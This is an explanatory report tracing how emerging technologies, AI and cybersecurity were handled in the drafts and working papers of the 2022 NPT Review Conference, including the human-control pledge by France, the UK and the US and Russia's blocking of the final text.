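# Emerging technologies and AI in the draft final document of the 2022 NPT Review Conference

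## How the 2022 conference drafted its final document and why it failed

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Its parties meet roughly every five years at a Review Conference to assess the treaty and try to agree on a final document. The tenth conference met in New York from 1 to 26 August 2022 and did not agree on one because Russia rejected the text on the last day. That text, the United Nations' *Working paper of the President on the Final Document* (2022), is 36 pages long and never mentions artificial intelligence (AI). The phrase "emerging technologies" occurs once, in a sub-paragraph committing the nuclear-weapon states to talk about their "potential implications". "Cybersecurity" occurs twice, both times as part of protecting nuclear material and facilities from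 intruders.

Emerging technologies are those that are not yet mature or widely used but that governments expect to affect security. Common examples are AI, cyber capabilities and hypersonic weapons (missiles that manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound). The President's text does not define the term.

### The treaty and its reviews

The NPT recognises only China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states. They undertake not to transfer nuclear weapons to others and, under Article VI, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. In exchange, all other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). All parties keep the right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. *UN chief disappointed nuclear treaty conference ends without consensus* (Global Issues, 2022) gives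 the membership as 191 countries. *The World’s Most Important Nuclear Treaty Faces New Threats, Familiar Failures* (Union of Concerned Scientists) lists India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and South Sudan as outside the treaty.

Article VIII of the treaty provides for a review every five years, according to the conference background from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. In 1995, when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, they also decided that each review should look forward as well as back. Accordingly, the first 186 paragraphs of the 2022 draft review how states have carried out the treaty, article by article, and paragraph 187 lists 102 numbered commitments and recommendations for the years ahead. The phrase about emerging technologies is in item 37.

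A final document records what every party to the treaty, including the nuclear-armed ones, was willing to accept. It does not amend the treaty and no court enforces it, but parties hold one another to it at later conferences. In 2022 they were still arguing over promises from 2000 and 2010. A document's wording can also influence later agreements. Wilfred Wan, in *The 10th review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, traces a series of international conferences back to the 2010 document's language on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons. Those conferences led to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a separate agreement that bans the weapons outright. However, Mukhatzhanova (2022), in *10th NPT Review Conference*, observes that the nuclear-weapon states failed to implement most of the disarmament steps agreed at earlier conferences. A sentence on emerging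 technologies in an adopted document would have given other governments something to cite, with no guarantee that anyone would act on it.

The parties adopt a final document by consensus. The Associated Press reported in *Russia blocks final document at nuclear treaty conference* (2022) that the text needed the approval of all 191 parties. In practice, consensus means that no delegation in the room objects, so any one of them can block the document. The conferences of 1980, 1990, 2005 and 2015, four of the nine before 2022, ended without a substantive agreement, according to *10th NPT Review Conference* (Batsanov, Chernavskikh and Khlopkov, 2022). In 2015, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States objected in a dispute over a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East.

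The veto also affects earlier drafts, because drafters remove whatever they expect a delegation to refuse. Wan cites analysts who identified three such removals in 2022: a moratorium on producing nuclear-weapon material, because of China; unconditional promises not to use nuclear weapons against states without them, because of the United Kingdom; and discussion of no-first-use policies, because of France. The absence of a subject from the final text is therefore poor evidence that nobody raised it, and one has to check the earlier drafts.

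### From committee drafts to a single text

Three main committees did the first round of work, one for each of the treaty's pillars: disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. Military uses of technology fell mostly to Main Committee I, which reviewed nuclear disarmament. On the opening day the conference also created a smaller subsidiary body under each committee. The United Nations' *Decision on subsidiary bodies* (2022) assigned "nuclear disarmament and security assurances" to Subsidiary Body 1, under Lachezara Stoeva of Bulgaria. Security assurances are promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. The meetings were private, but any party to the treaty could attend. For disarmament, Main Committee I drafted the review of the past while Subsidiary Body 1 drafted the commitments for the future.

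Main Committee I and its subsidiary body each went through three drafts in a week, and the committee's third draft absorbed the subsidiary body's text. Neither they nor the other committees reached consensus, so on 22 August each committee chair submitted a working paper on their own authority. That night the conference President, Gustavo Zlauvinen of Argentina, combined the three papers into one draft final document.

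By then the real bargaining had begun to move into smaller groups. In the third week Zlauvinen had asked Jarmo Viinanen, a Finnish ambassador, to convene one at Finland's mission to the UN. Hernández and Kimball (2022), in *Russia Blocks NPT Conference Consensus Over Ukraine*, put it at some two dozen states. It included the five nuclear-weapon states, Iran, Japan, Austria, Indonesia (for the Non-Aligned Movement) and the New Agenda Coalition, a group of six states that press for disarmament. Other small groups settled single topics such as North Korea and submarine reactors. Mukhatzhanova considers this the most efficient way to find common language on contentious points, but notes that many delegations, and all outside observers, could not tell where the talks stood. That secrecy makes the history of a minor phrase hard to reconstruct, because the drafts show when wording was added or removed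 but seldom who asked for the change.

The dates below come mainly from Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 NPT Review Conference*, an archive that a disarmament advocacy group maintains.

| Date in August 2022 | Draft | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Subsidiary Body 1, draft report | Future commitments on disarmament, first version |
| 12 | Main Committee I, draft report | Review of past disarmament record, first version |
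| 15 | Subsidiary Body 1, revised draft | Second version |
| 16 | Main Committee I, revised draft | Second version |
| 17 | Subsidiary Body 1, second revised draft | Third version |
| 19 | Main Committee I, second revised draft | Third version, merged with Subsidiary Body 1 |
| 22 | President's draft final document | First text to cover all three pillars |
| 25, morning | President's revised draft | After the first small-group talks |
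| 25, evening | President's second revised draft | The version before delegations on the last day |
| 26 | President's final text (working paper 77) | Last version, never adopted |

The draft of 22 August already had 195 paragraphs and sub-paragraphs over 34 pages, according to *State Parties Fail to Achieve Consensus at The NPT Review Conference* (2022), a running account by the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group. Some of its substance was later removed. LCNP (2022), a lawyers' group that works on nuclear policy, points to a pledge by the five nuclear-weapon states to open a dialogue on a multilateral arms control framework, which was in this draft but not in the last one. The text seems to have changed little between the evening of 25 August and the final version of 26 August, since the paragraph numbers that Wan cites from the evening draft match those in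 the final version.

The UN publishes a three-part "Final Document" of the 2022 conference, which can confuse anyone looking for the outcome. The United Nations document list shows that its parts cover the organisation of the meeting, the papers issued there, and the summary records with the list of participants. The negotiated text exists only as the President's working paper.

### Risk reduction and nuclear command and control

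The draft's only reference to emerging technologies is in its measures on risk reduction. In NPT diplomacy, risk reduction means steps that make nuclear use through miscalculation, misunderstanding or accident less likely while the weapons still exist. Many states without nuclear weapons distrust the idea because a government can reduce risks while keeping its whole arsenal. The President's final text addresses this concern by stating that risk reduction is "neither a substitute nor a prerequisite for nuclear disarmament". Under the text, the nuclear-weapon states would intensify dialogue on doctrines, arsenals and emerging technologies, build crisis-proof communication lines, keep weapons at the lowest possible alert levels, and try to increase the time available for decisions. They would also be called upon to report on these measures at later meetings.

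AI bears on those measures through nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and systems through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use, and orders or prevents it. Satellites and radars supply warning data, officers judge whether an attack is real, a leader decides, and communication links carry the order to the forces. AI could sort warning data faster and might catch errors that tired people miss. It could also classify a harmless event as an attack, especially an event unlike anything in its training data, and officers with minutes to spare may find it hard to overrule a result that looks certain. Faster analysis may not give a leader more time if military planners use the gain to demand a faster response. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports a similar warning from a forum in New York, that AI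 in defence systems could leave decision-makers less time to defuse a crisis. The usual proposed remedy is human control, the principle that people, not automated systems, decide whether to use nuclear weapons. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to guarantee human control. This principle does not by itself ensure that the person deciding has sound data or enough time to question it.

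A cyber attack could damage the same chain on purpose. An intruder who alters warning data could make an attack appear where there is none, or hide a real one. An intruder who cuts communications could prevent a leader from ordering a launch, calling one off, or asking the other side's leader what is happening. Even an intrusion meant only for spying is risky, because the victim may not be able to tell it from preparation for a strike. Crisis-proof communication lines and longer decision times, both in the 2022 text, would help against several of these dangers, but the drafters did not connect either measure to AI or cyber attack.

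### The Russian objection

Disagreement over the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe, stopped the document. Russian forces had seized the plant in March 2022, while Ukrainian staff continued to run it. Reports of shelling at the site arrived as the conference's first week ended, and Russia and Ukraine blamed each other. Ukraine and dozens of other countries wanted the document to state Russia's responsibility. In Main Committee III on 18 August, the Russian representative asked for every paragraph on Ukraine to be deleted, including "nominally neutral" ones. During the final days, the drafters added a direct call on Russia to hand back control of the facilities, then removed it.

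The compromise did not name Russia, but it expressed "grave concern" about military activities at or near Ukraine's nuclear plants and about the loss of Ukrainian control over them, and it stressed the importance of ensuring that control. By Mukhatzhanova's account, Russia brought President Zlauvinen amendments on the afternoon of 26 August, too late to negotiate. Zlauvinen told the closing session that he had learned of one state's specific objections only at midday. Igor Vishnevetsky of the Russian foreign ministry then told the meeting there was no consensus.

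Russia said it objected to five paragraphs but did not identify them, according to the United Nations' *Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference Ends without Adopting Substantive Outcome Document*. They seem to be the five passages in the final text that concern Ukraine's nuclear facilities, four of which name Zaporizhzhia, but this is not certain. Wan reports that the amendments also touched on the Budapest Memorandum, the 1994 agreement in which Russia and others gave Ukraine security assurances when it joined the NPT. A sixth paragraph covers that memorandum. The Arms Control Association's account mentions only paragraph 34, which concerns military activities and lost control.

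Accounts differ on whether Russia's objection came as a surprise. Batsanov and colleagues, whose account is much more sympathetic to Moscow, write that Russia made several written proposals which others ignored, and that Western delegations must have known its red lines. They describe those lines as any criticism of Russia over Ukraine, even implicit, any wording that could help change the situation on the battlefield, and any doubt about Crimea's status as part of Russia. The final text crossed them by supporting the restoration of safety at Ukraine's facilities "within its internationally recognized borders", which include Crimea. Russia had also called the Zaporizhzhia language unacceptable in open debate on 22 August, so its general objection was known. Still, Mukhatzhanova found that Russia apparently sought no direct consultations on a compromise, and that diplomats in the small-group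 talks noticed how little its delegation engaged on other subjects. She suggests that Russia was waiting for the conference to collapse over something else.

Russia's objection alone prevented adoption. Austria called the text very disappointing, and the New Agenda Coalition would have joined consensus only reluctantly, but no other delegation openly opposed it. Russia insisted that many delegations were unhappy with the document and that this amounted to a lack of consensus. The first claim was true, but the other delegations' statements over the next few hours contradicted the second. The parties agreed to meet again in 2026, and that conference was the third in a row to fail, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*.

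Technology was not among the stated reasons for the 2022 collapse. In his closing remarks, the Russian delegate complained about military cooperation between nuclear-weapon states and their allies, NATO's nuclear arrangements and what he called the politicisation of the meeting. The United Nations summary of that session records no delegation raising AI, cyber risks or emerging technologies. The text Russia rejected already made no mention of AI, so Russia's veto cannot explain the omission.

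## What states and experts asked the conference to say about AI and cyber risks

On 12 August 2022, the day the first disarmament drafts appeared, 31 states asked the conference in writing to encourage the nuclear-weapon states to work on the dangers of AI, machine learning and cyber capabilities. Other governments submitted papers on hacking, automation and human control of nuclear decisions.

States made these requests in working papers, which present arguments or suggested wording from a state or group of states to the other parties. A working paper needs nobody's approval and has no effect unless the drafters use it. The United Nations' *Documents* page lists 77 of them for 2022, and the last is the President's final text. No title mentions AI, cyber risks or emerging technologies, so the requests appear inside papers on broader subjects. Four papers on nuclear risk contain most of the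 requests. Some states wanted nuclear-armed governments to discuss the technologies, some wanted restraint and better protection of nuclear systems, and three nuclear-weapon states offered a pledge of human control.

### Dialogue among the nuclear-weapon states

The most detailed request came from the Stockholm Initiative, a group of 16 states without nuclear weapons that includes Sweden, Germany, Japan and Indonesia. *A nuclear risk reduction package* (2022) asked the conference to encourage the five nuclear-weapon states to do further work on risk reduction, for instance in a working group. One suggested subject was "steps to reduce the likelihood of new technologies" creating or worsening nuclear risks. The paper lists "cyber, artificial intelligence, machine learning" and delivery systems (the missiles and aircraft that carry warheads). The five states would also consider how some technologies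 might reduce risks.

A second request, open to everyone, was for the conference to encourage more research and dialogue on what emerging technologies mean for nuclear risk. The text again mentions offensive cyber capabilities and AI.

Under both requests, the five nuclear-weapon states would talk and decide for themselves what steps, if any, to take. Neither request contains a rule about AI. But the package included follow-up that would have made inaction more visible. Risk reduction would become a standing item at NPT meetings, and co-facilitators from nuclear-weapon and other states would lead discussions between sessions and report to the next conference, then due in 2025. The Initiative also wanted the five to include other states in their dialogue and suggested that the conference consider a UN expert group or working group on the subject.

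Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers submitted to the 2022 NPT Review Conference* lists 20 states as backers of the first version: the five Nordic countries, six others in Europe (Belgium, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland), five in Asia (Japan, South Korea, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Jordan), and Argentina, Canada, Ethiopia and New Zealand. Eleven more joined for the revision of 12 August: Albania, Australia, Bolivia, Greece, Moldova, North Macedonia, Palau, the Philippines, Slovenia, Thailand and Uruguay. Sixteen of the 31 were allies under American nuclear protection, 13 of them in NATO, but the group also included non-aligned states such as Indonesia and Bolivia. None of the five governments that would have held the dialogue supported the paper.

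The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative had made a shorter request a year earlier. Its 12 member states are Australia, Canada, Chile, Germany, Japan, Mexico, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Poland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Their *Recommendations for consideration by the tenth Review Conference of the Parties* (2021) list eleven subjects for further work on practical risk reduction. The eighth is "Minimizing vulnerabilities related to potentially disruptive new technologies and cybercapacities". This item does not mention AI by name, assign the work to anyone or specify which vulnerabilities it covers. They could be weak points in a state's own warning computers or its exposure to an opponent's new missiles.

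Experts outside government had also favoured discussion. *The P5 Process*, a King's College London paper from the time of the pandemic, recommended that the five and other parties consider the impact of emerging technology. ("P5" is diplomatic shorthand for the five nuclear-weapon states, which are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council.)

South Africa thought this kind of dialogue was not enough. According to the *Summary record of the 1st meeting* (2022), its delegate to Main Committee I said on 4 August that risk reduction measures should go beyond political signals from the nuclear-weapon states and talks among them. This complaint was reasonable, because those states had left many earlier promises unfulfilled. On AI, though, there was a practical case for starting with talks. Outsiders know little about the software in any country's nuclear command system, and governments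 would need some shared understanding of what counts as AI before they could agree on limits.

### Restraint and protection from cyber attack

Austria submitted a more demanding paper, and 16 states joined it for the revised version of 10 August. Nine were Latin American (Mexico, Guatemala, Honduras, Costa Rica, Colombia, Ecuador, Peru, Chile and Paraguay), and the others were Liechtenstein, Malta, San Marino, Kazakhstan, Thailand, Nigeria and Kiribati. Most of the 16 supported the treaty banning nuclear weapons. In *Measures to reduce the breadth of risks associated with nuclear weapons* (2022), the 17 states argued that new technologies had already made nuclear weapons more dangerous. They said that hypersonic missiles cut reaction time, hacking opens new weaknesses, and automation has increased "the potential for error and fast-tracked escalation". They listed the exposure of command systems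 and early warning networks to cyber attack among the causes of a growing risk of nuclear detonation.

The 17 states wanted the final document to include a list of measures for all states possessing nuclear weapons and for "other relevant States". Two of the measures concern technology directly:

- "Ensure the protection of nuclear-weapon command and control systems from cyberthreats".
- Refrain from developing and using "new nuclear weapon technologies" until the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would prohibit all nuclear explosions, enters into force.

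The second measure probably covers only new warhead designs, despite its broad wording, because the rest of the same item is about nuclear testing. If so, it would not cover AI in a warning system. A separately requested commitment not to introduce new nuclear delivery systems would cover a nuclear-armed hypersonic missile.

In the cyber measure, the 17 states asked nuclear-armed governments to protect their own nuclear command networks from intrusion. They did not ask governments to stop breaking into each other's networks. Every nuclear-armed government already has reason to protect its own system, so it could accept the measure without giving up much. Other states could hardly check whether it had complied, since proving in detail that its defences were strong would also help attackers.

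None of the measures mentions automation, even though the paper twice describes it as a danger. The list's age may explain this, since Austria and its partners took most of the measures, including the one on cyber threats, from the 2016 report of a UN working group on disarmament. Some of the measures would still have limited the harm from a faulty automated warning. One measure was an end to launch-on-warning, the practice of preparing to fire missiles as soon as sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. Without this practice, a state would have more time to discover that an alarm was false, whether the cause was a hacker, a software error or a failed sensor.

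The paper also addressed all states that possess nuclear weapons, not just the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT. The nuclear-armed states outside the treaty took no part in the consensus, so a final document could only urge them to act.

### The three-state pledge of human control

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the only explicit promise about human control in these papers. Their *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (29 July 2022) commits them to keeping human "control and involvement" wherever an action is "critical to informing and executing" their decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The paper mentions neither AI nor cyber risks.

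The word "informing" extends the pledge beyond the launch decision. The three states also promised human control over the steps that supply the leader with information and the steps that carry out the order. A promise about the launch decision alone would allow software to assess an attack without supervision, provided that a leader then gave the order. However, the states did not define which actions are "critical", and "involvement" could describe an officer who approves a computer's assessment without the means to question it. A neighbouring pledge to have procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis" partly addresses this.

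The three governments presented human control as "long-standing policy", so the pledge required no change in their conduct. They offered no reporting or verification for it. A ministerial statement published by the UK government describes the paper as setting out responsible practices and how the three would carry them forward. The governments said they were ready to work with others on elements that the conference "could endorse", including human control. They encouraged other states to match their transparency about nuclear policy and budgets, but did not encourage them to match the pledge on human control.

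Russia's invasion of Ukraine also made it harder for all five nuclear-weapon states to make a joint commitment. In December 2021, two months before the invasion, the five had together submitted *Strategic risk reduction* (2021), in which they recognised a shared responsibility to reduce the risk of nuclear conflict. The three-state paper opens by condemning the invasion and Russia's "reckless nuclear actions", so Russia was unlikely to welcome it as a basis for common wording, whatever it thought of human control.

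### AI and 3D printing as aids to proliferation

A group of early-career experts raised a different danger, that new technologies such as 3D printing and AI could help more countries acquire nuclear weapons. They wrote that the specific risks were "largely unknown". South Korea, the UN disarmament office and the British American Security Information Council, a think tank, submitted the group's recommendations as *Youth, disarmament and non-proliferation* (2022).

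They did not describe how this might happen. A common worry about 3D printing is that a government could make parts that export controls would stop it from buying. AI might help a weapons programme with engineering problems for which it lacks specialists.

The experts asked for the IAEA to study particular technologies that existing institutions regulate poorly or not at all, and to research how new technologies could improve its own inspections. They warned against assuming that technology brings only danger, and cited the international network that monitors for nuclear tests as a case where it had helped. None of their recommendations concerns AI in nuclear command and control.

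The paper is dated 26 August, the last day of the conference, which was too late to influence the drafting. But the experts had already presented its ideas to Gustavo Zlauvinen, while he was still president-designate, and to Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA.

### How the requests compare

| Paper | Backed by | Request on technology | Addressed to | Technologies named in the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
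| Stockholm Initiative, WP.9/Rev.1 | 31 states | Discuss and research the risks | The five nuclear-weapon states; all states for research | Cyber, AI, machine learning, delivery systems |
| Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, WP.10 | 12 states | Work on minimising vulnerabilities | Nobody in particular | "New technologies and cybercapacities" |
| Austria and partners, WP.60/Rev.1 | 17 states | Protect command systems; refrain from new weapon technologies | All states possessing nuclear weapons, and others concerned | Cyber threats, "new nuclear weapon technologies" |
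| France, the United Kingdom and the United States, WP.70 | 3 states | Keep human control of nuclear decisions | Themselves | None |
| Early-career experts, WP.74 | South Korea and two organisations | Study proliferation risks and benefits | IAEA | AI, 3D printing |

The papers that mentioned AI asked only for discussion or research, and the firmer commitments in other papers did not mention it. No paper asked all nuclear-armed states to keep AI out of launch decisions. A drafter who wanted a sentence on AI and human control would have had to combine the Stockholm Initiative's reference to AI with the three-state pledge on human control.

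Forty-nine states without nuclear weapons, about a quarter of the treaty's members, backed at least one of the first three papers in the table. Only Kazakhstan and Thailand backed both the Stockholm paper, which emphasized dialogue, and the Austrian paper, which listed obligations.

### What delegations said in open meetings

States said much less about these technologies aloud. Main Committee I heard 26 statements at its first meeting on 4 August, and the summary record shows no mention of AI in any of them. Seven of the speakers represented states that backed the Stockholm package. Two of them, Belgium and Finland, urged the committee to use it, but neither singled out its proposals on technology. Summary records are condensed, so a passing remark could be missing, but AI would probably appear in the record if a delegation had treated it as a priority.

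Switzerland came closest to asking the conference to address cyber risks. It wanted the nuclear-weapon states' talks on strategic stability to include more participants over time and to cover "cyberspace, outer space and hypersonic weapons". Cuba criticised the automation of conventional weapons and their growing links with nuclear systems, citing both as evidence that states were failing to comply with the NPT. The US delegate criticised rivals over hypersonic weapons, saying that the United States was developing no nuclear-armed ones and that two other nuclear-weapon states could not say the same. Neither the United States nor France repeated the pledge of human control.

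China spoke at that meeting only to answer American criticism. Its delegate criticised US missile defences and new nuclear weapons, and said that arms control dialogue could not be separated from the wider relationship between the two countries. Russia did not speak. The next day, the PIR Center, a Russian research institute, reported that Russia's main points in the committee were the need to bring Britain and France into disarmament negotiations and the limits of verification. Both countries spoke on 12 August, but about security assurances, according to the *Summary record of the 4th meeting* (2022). In the conference's general debate, according to the United Nations, Russia took credit for extending New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

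China had nevertheless accepted AI as a subject for talks among the five nuclear-weapon states. A statement on the Chinese foreign ministry's website, apparently from 2022, calls on all nuclear-weapon states to hold "in-depth dialogues" on missile defence, outer space, cyberspace and AI. It adds that risk reduction must take account of countries' different security circumstances. The statement is close to what the Stockholm Initiative wanted, so it is hard to assume that China would have refused any mention of AI.

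In these statements, neither China nor Russia objects to wording on AI, and no state appears to press hard for it. Either could have happened in Subsidiary Body 1. Acheson (2022), in *NPT News in Review, Vol. 17, No. 3*, notes that its meetings were closed to civil society groups, which usually publish accounts of who said what.

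## What the successive drafts said about technology, cyber risks and AI

The President's final text would have committed the nuclear-weapon states to discuss emerging technologies, but not to limit their use. A 2024 analysis quotes a much stronger sentence from the draft, which would also have committed those states to refrain from risky actions involving new technologies. That sentence is not in the final text. It may come from an earlier version, but the evidence for this is indirect.

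### The wording from draft to draft

Any wording on emerging technologies probably started in Subsidiary Body 1, which drafted the future commitments on disarmament. Campaigners had no right to receive its drafts and got copies from friendly diplomats and journalists, according to *First drafts of NPT review conference outcome documents are released* (2022), by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). ICAN counted 29 actions in the first version, of 12 August, and welcomed several new measures on nuclear risk, such as keeping weapons at lower readiness, but did not mention technology. *No-First-Use and the NPT Review Conference* (2022), by Salisbury CND, a local British disarmament group, quotes the same draft on no-first-use but not on technology. Both groups were mainly interested in other subjects, so the draft could have contained a clause on technology that they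 did not mention.

Main Committee I's revised draft of 16 August, the United Nations' *Draft Report of Main Committee 1 of the 10th NPT Review Conference* (2022), contains nothing on emerging technologies, cyber risks or AI. This omission is weak evidence of what the other drafts contained, because the committee was reviewing what states had already done.

Reaching Critical Will lists every draft, but the full texts of most of them were not available to check.

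| Date in August 2022 | Document | Paragraph | Wording on technology | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Main Committee I, first draft | Unknown | Full text not available | Unknown |
| 12, 15 and 17 | Subsidiary Body 1, three drafts | Unknown | Full texts not available | Unknown |
| 16 | Main Committee I, revised draft | None | None | Nobody |
| 19 | Merged committee draft | Unknown | Full text not available | Unknown |
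| 22 | President's draft | Unknown (commitments in 152) | Full text not available | Unknown |
| 25, morning | President's revised draft | Unknown | Full text not available | Unknown |
| 25, evening | President's second revised draft | 187, item 37 | Probably the same as the final text | Nuclear-weapon states |
| 26 | President's final text | 187, item 37(a) | Dialogue on "the potential implications of emerging technologies" | Nuclear-weapon states |
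| 26 | President's final text | 187, item 19 | Dialogue on concerns about "new types of delivery systems" | Nuclear-weapon states |
| 26 | President's final text | 187, item 23 | No "use of new nuclear weapons technologies" before the test ban takes effect | All states |
| 26 | President's final text | 43 | Cybersecurity as part of nuclear security | All parties |
| 26 | President's final text | 187, item 63 | Encouragement to maintain high standards of nuclear security, including cybersecurity | All states |
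| 26 | President's final text | 25 | Note of technological developments in nuclear activities | Nobody |
| 26 | President's final text | 187, item 56 | Regular evaluation of IAEA safeguards "in light of technological developments" | Nobody in particular |

The surviving technology clause was probably in place by the evening of 25 August. *2022 NPT Review Conference* (Burroughs, 2022), a commentary for the lawyers' group LCNP, links to that evening's draft and quotes item 37, including words from the same sub-paragraph as the clause. The quotations match the final text, including the page number. According to the United Nations record of the closing session, President Zlauvinen put the evening draft to the conference for adoption the next day.

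### The sentence Williams quotes

*The nuclear order and emerging technologies* (2024), a paper for King's College London by Heather Williams, quotes the stronger sentence. Williams directs a project on nuclear issues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. According to her paper, the draft committed the nuclear-weapon states to take steps to understand and minimise "vulnerabilities related to potentially disruptive new technologies and cyber capacities" as they relate to nuclear weapons, and to "refrain from any actions" involving these technologies "that could increase nuclear risks".

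Williams's endnote for the quotation is "Ibid.", which refers to the President's final text of 26 August, but the sentence does not appear in that text. Other details in her paper do not match the final text either. She counts 27 uses of the word "technology" in the draft, but the final text has more than 30, even without the plural. She also says the draft sets three priorities for future work: understanding the risks, developing ways to reduce them, and identifying beneficial uses. The final text does not include these. She may have worked from an earlier version and cited the last one by mistake, although a miscount could explain the difference in numbers.

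The quoted sentence looks like real conference drafting. Its wording from "vulnerabilities" to "cyber capacities" matches, apart from one space, that of the 2021 paper by the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative. The item in that paper contains no duty to refrain from anything, so it cannot be the source of the whole quotation, but a drafter could have built on it. The quoted sentence also begins "To take steps", which would fit item 37, where each sub-paragraph completes the phrase "nuclear-weapon States also commit".

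The President's draft of 22 August is a plausible source. It contained duties of restraint that are missing from the final text. Burroughs quotes one, item 32(c), under which states would have refrained from "directly and indirectly threatening the use of nuclear weapons" for purposes such as coercion. He does not mention a sentence on technology, but his commentary covers only selected changes. An earlier committee draft could equally be the source.

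It is therefore too early to conclude that negotiators dropped the sentence. There is better evidence that they dropped the call for no-first-use policies. Salisbury CND quotes that passage from the 12 August draft, and Burroughs reports that the call was still in the 22 August draft but not in the final version. If the technology sentence was also in the 22 August draft, negotiators probably removed it within the next three days.

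### The recorded debate on risk reduction

No available record explains any change to the wording on technology. The closest evidence is from 19 August, when Main Committee I discussed the merged draft for an hour and a half. The United Nations' *第一主要委员会第 8 次会议简要记录* (2022), the Chinese edition of the meeting's summary record, shows no speaker mentioning emerging technologies, cyber risks or AI. Delegations did disagree about how much the text should include on risk reduction and how specific it should be.

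China wanted less detail on risk reduction. Its delegate said that no measure suited every country and that each required voluntary consultation with the states concerned. He preferred to agree on basic principles, and had reservations about a "shopping list" of measures that states had not yet fully discussed. But Australia warned that diluting practical measures into general principles would be extremely disappointing.

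South Africa objected to the emphasis on risk reduction, which it said gave an illusion of action. It wanted more about disarmament and could not accept risk reduction as the core of the outcome. France was satisfied with the language on risk reduction, apart from some adjustments. The United Kingdom welcomed much of it but rejected the way one paragraph related risk reduction to disarmament. Its delegate said that risk reduction complemented disarmament and was neither a substitute for it nor something to trade for it. Item 36 of the final text contains a similar position.

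China could have objected that states had not discussed what a detailed sentence on technology required, and South Africa that such a sentence added to a part of the text that was already too prominent. This is inference, since neither delegation singled out technology in its objections. China's objection is also only a partial explanation, because the final text kept several specific measures, such as data exchange agreements between nuclear-weapon states.

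Austria came closest to asking for a cyber measure that day. According to the United Nations record, its delegate wanted the draft to include a list of measures that Austria had proposed based on a UN working group's report. This was probably the list in Austria's working paper, which included protecting nuclear command systems from cyber threats. His request implies that the merged draft did not contain the full list. The final text does not contain the cyber measure.

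Mukhatzhanova writes that the later revisions drew on closed plenary sessions and small-group talks, including those at Finland's mission. If anyone objected to a sentence on technology, they may well have done so in those meetings.

### What the surviving clause would have required

Under item 37(a) the nuclear-weapon states "commit", which is firm language in a document of this kind, but only "to intensify regular dialogue". A government could comply by holding more meetings, even if nobody learned anything from them. Under the sentence that Williams quotes, the same governments would have taken steps to understand and minimise vulnerabilities, which might have required them to test their warning software or disconnect a system that an intruder could reach.

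The subject of the dialogue is also very broad, because "potential implications" could be good or bad and the clause does not limit them to nuclear weapons. The five states could spend a session on how better satellites might help to verify disarmament without discussing their own command systems. The quoted sentence is narrower, because it concerns weaknesses related to nuclear weapons and mentions cyber capacities. Neither version names AI, though either could cover it.

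Unlike item 37(a), the quoted sentence contains a duty of restraint, which is sweeping if read literally. Breaking into another country's nuclear warning network could clearly increase nuclear risks. Automating part of one's own network might do so too, although a government could argue that the software made errors less likely. The duty would have been hard to enforce because each state would have judged its own conduct, but other states could still have cited it when criticising a particular cyber operation or weapon programme.

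The duty's breadth may also have made it hard to accept. Burroughs suggests that the pledge on nuclear threats in the 22 August draft met this problem, since most of the nuclear-weapon states could not see how to distinguish threats envisaged in their own doctrines from "coercion". The final text asks them only to refrain from "inflammatory rhetoric". Similarly, a government modernising its forces might have hesitated to renounce any technological step that someone could call risky, though there is no direct evidence that any did.

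Item 37(a) goes further than the quoted sentence in that its dialogue would include states without nuclear weapons. The quoted sentence does not mention these states. Under 37(a), a country such as Indonesia or Mexico could have asked the five nuclear-weapon states directly what they were doing with AI, though the five would not have had to answer.

Reporting would have put some pressure on the nuclear-weapon states. Item 38 calls upon them to report on "the above commitments" at later NPT meetings. Item 35 is firmer, stating that they "will present national reports twice in every review cycle", using a standard form that covers risk reduction measures, and that other parties would have time to discuss the reports. But a report on item 37(a) could just list the meetings held. A duty to minimise vulnerabilities would have given other states more to ask about, though the answers might still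 have lacked detail, since the standard form and the measures in item 37 are "without prejudice to national security".

### Cybersecurity, safeguards and new weapons

The two references to cybersecurity concern the protection of nuclear material and facilities, for example against a hacker who disables the alarms at a fuel store. In paragraph 43 the parties commit to addressing "existing and emerging nuclear security threats", while item 63 only encourages all states to maintain the highest possible standards. Paragraph 42 leaves responsibility for nuclear security entirely with each state.

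Paragraph 43 refers to "all nuclear material", which could include military stocks. Even if it does, the passage would not naturally cover an early-warning satellite or the communication link that carries a launch order.

The passages on safeguards concern the IAEA inspections that check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. Paragraph 25 notes technological developments in nuclear activities and in equipment specially designed for handling or producing the relevant materials. An ordinary 3D printer would probably fall outside this description. Item 56 is broader, because it recommends regular evaluation of safeguards in light of technological developments of any kind. It could cover new ways to make weapon parts, or AI tools that help inspectors search images, but it does not call for a study of either, which the early-career experts had wanted.

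Only paragraph 54 mentions software. It notes that some supplier states have adopted a control list for exports, including software, that have both civilian and nuclear uses. The paragraph addresses the risk that an export might help another country build a weapon, not the software that existing nuclear forces already use.

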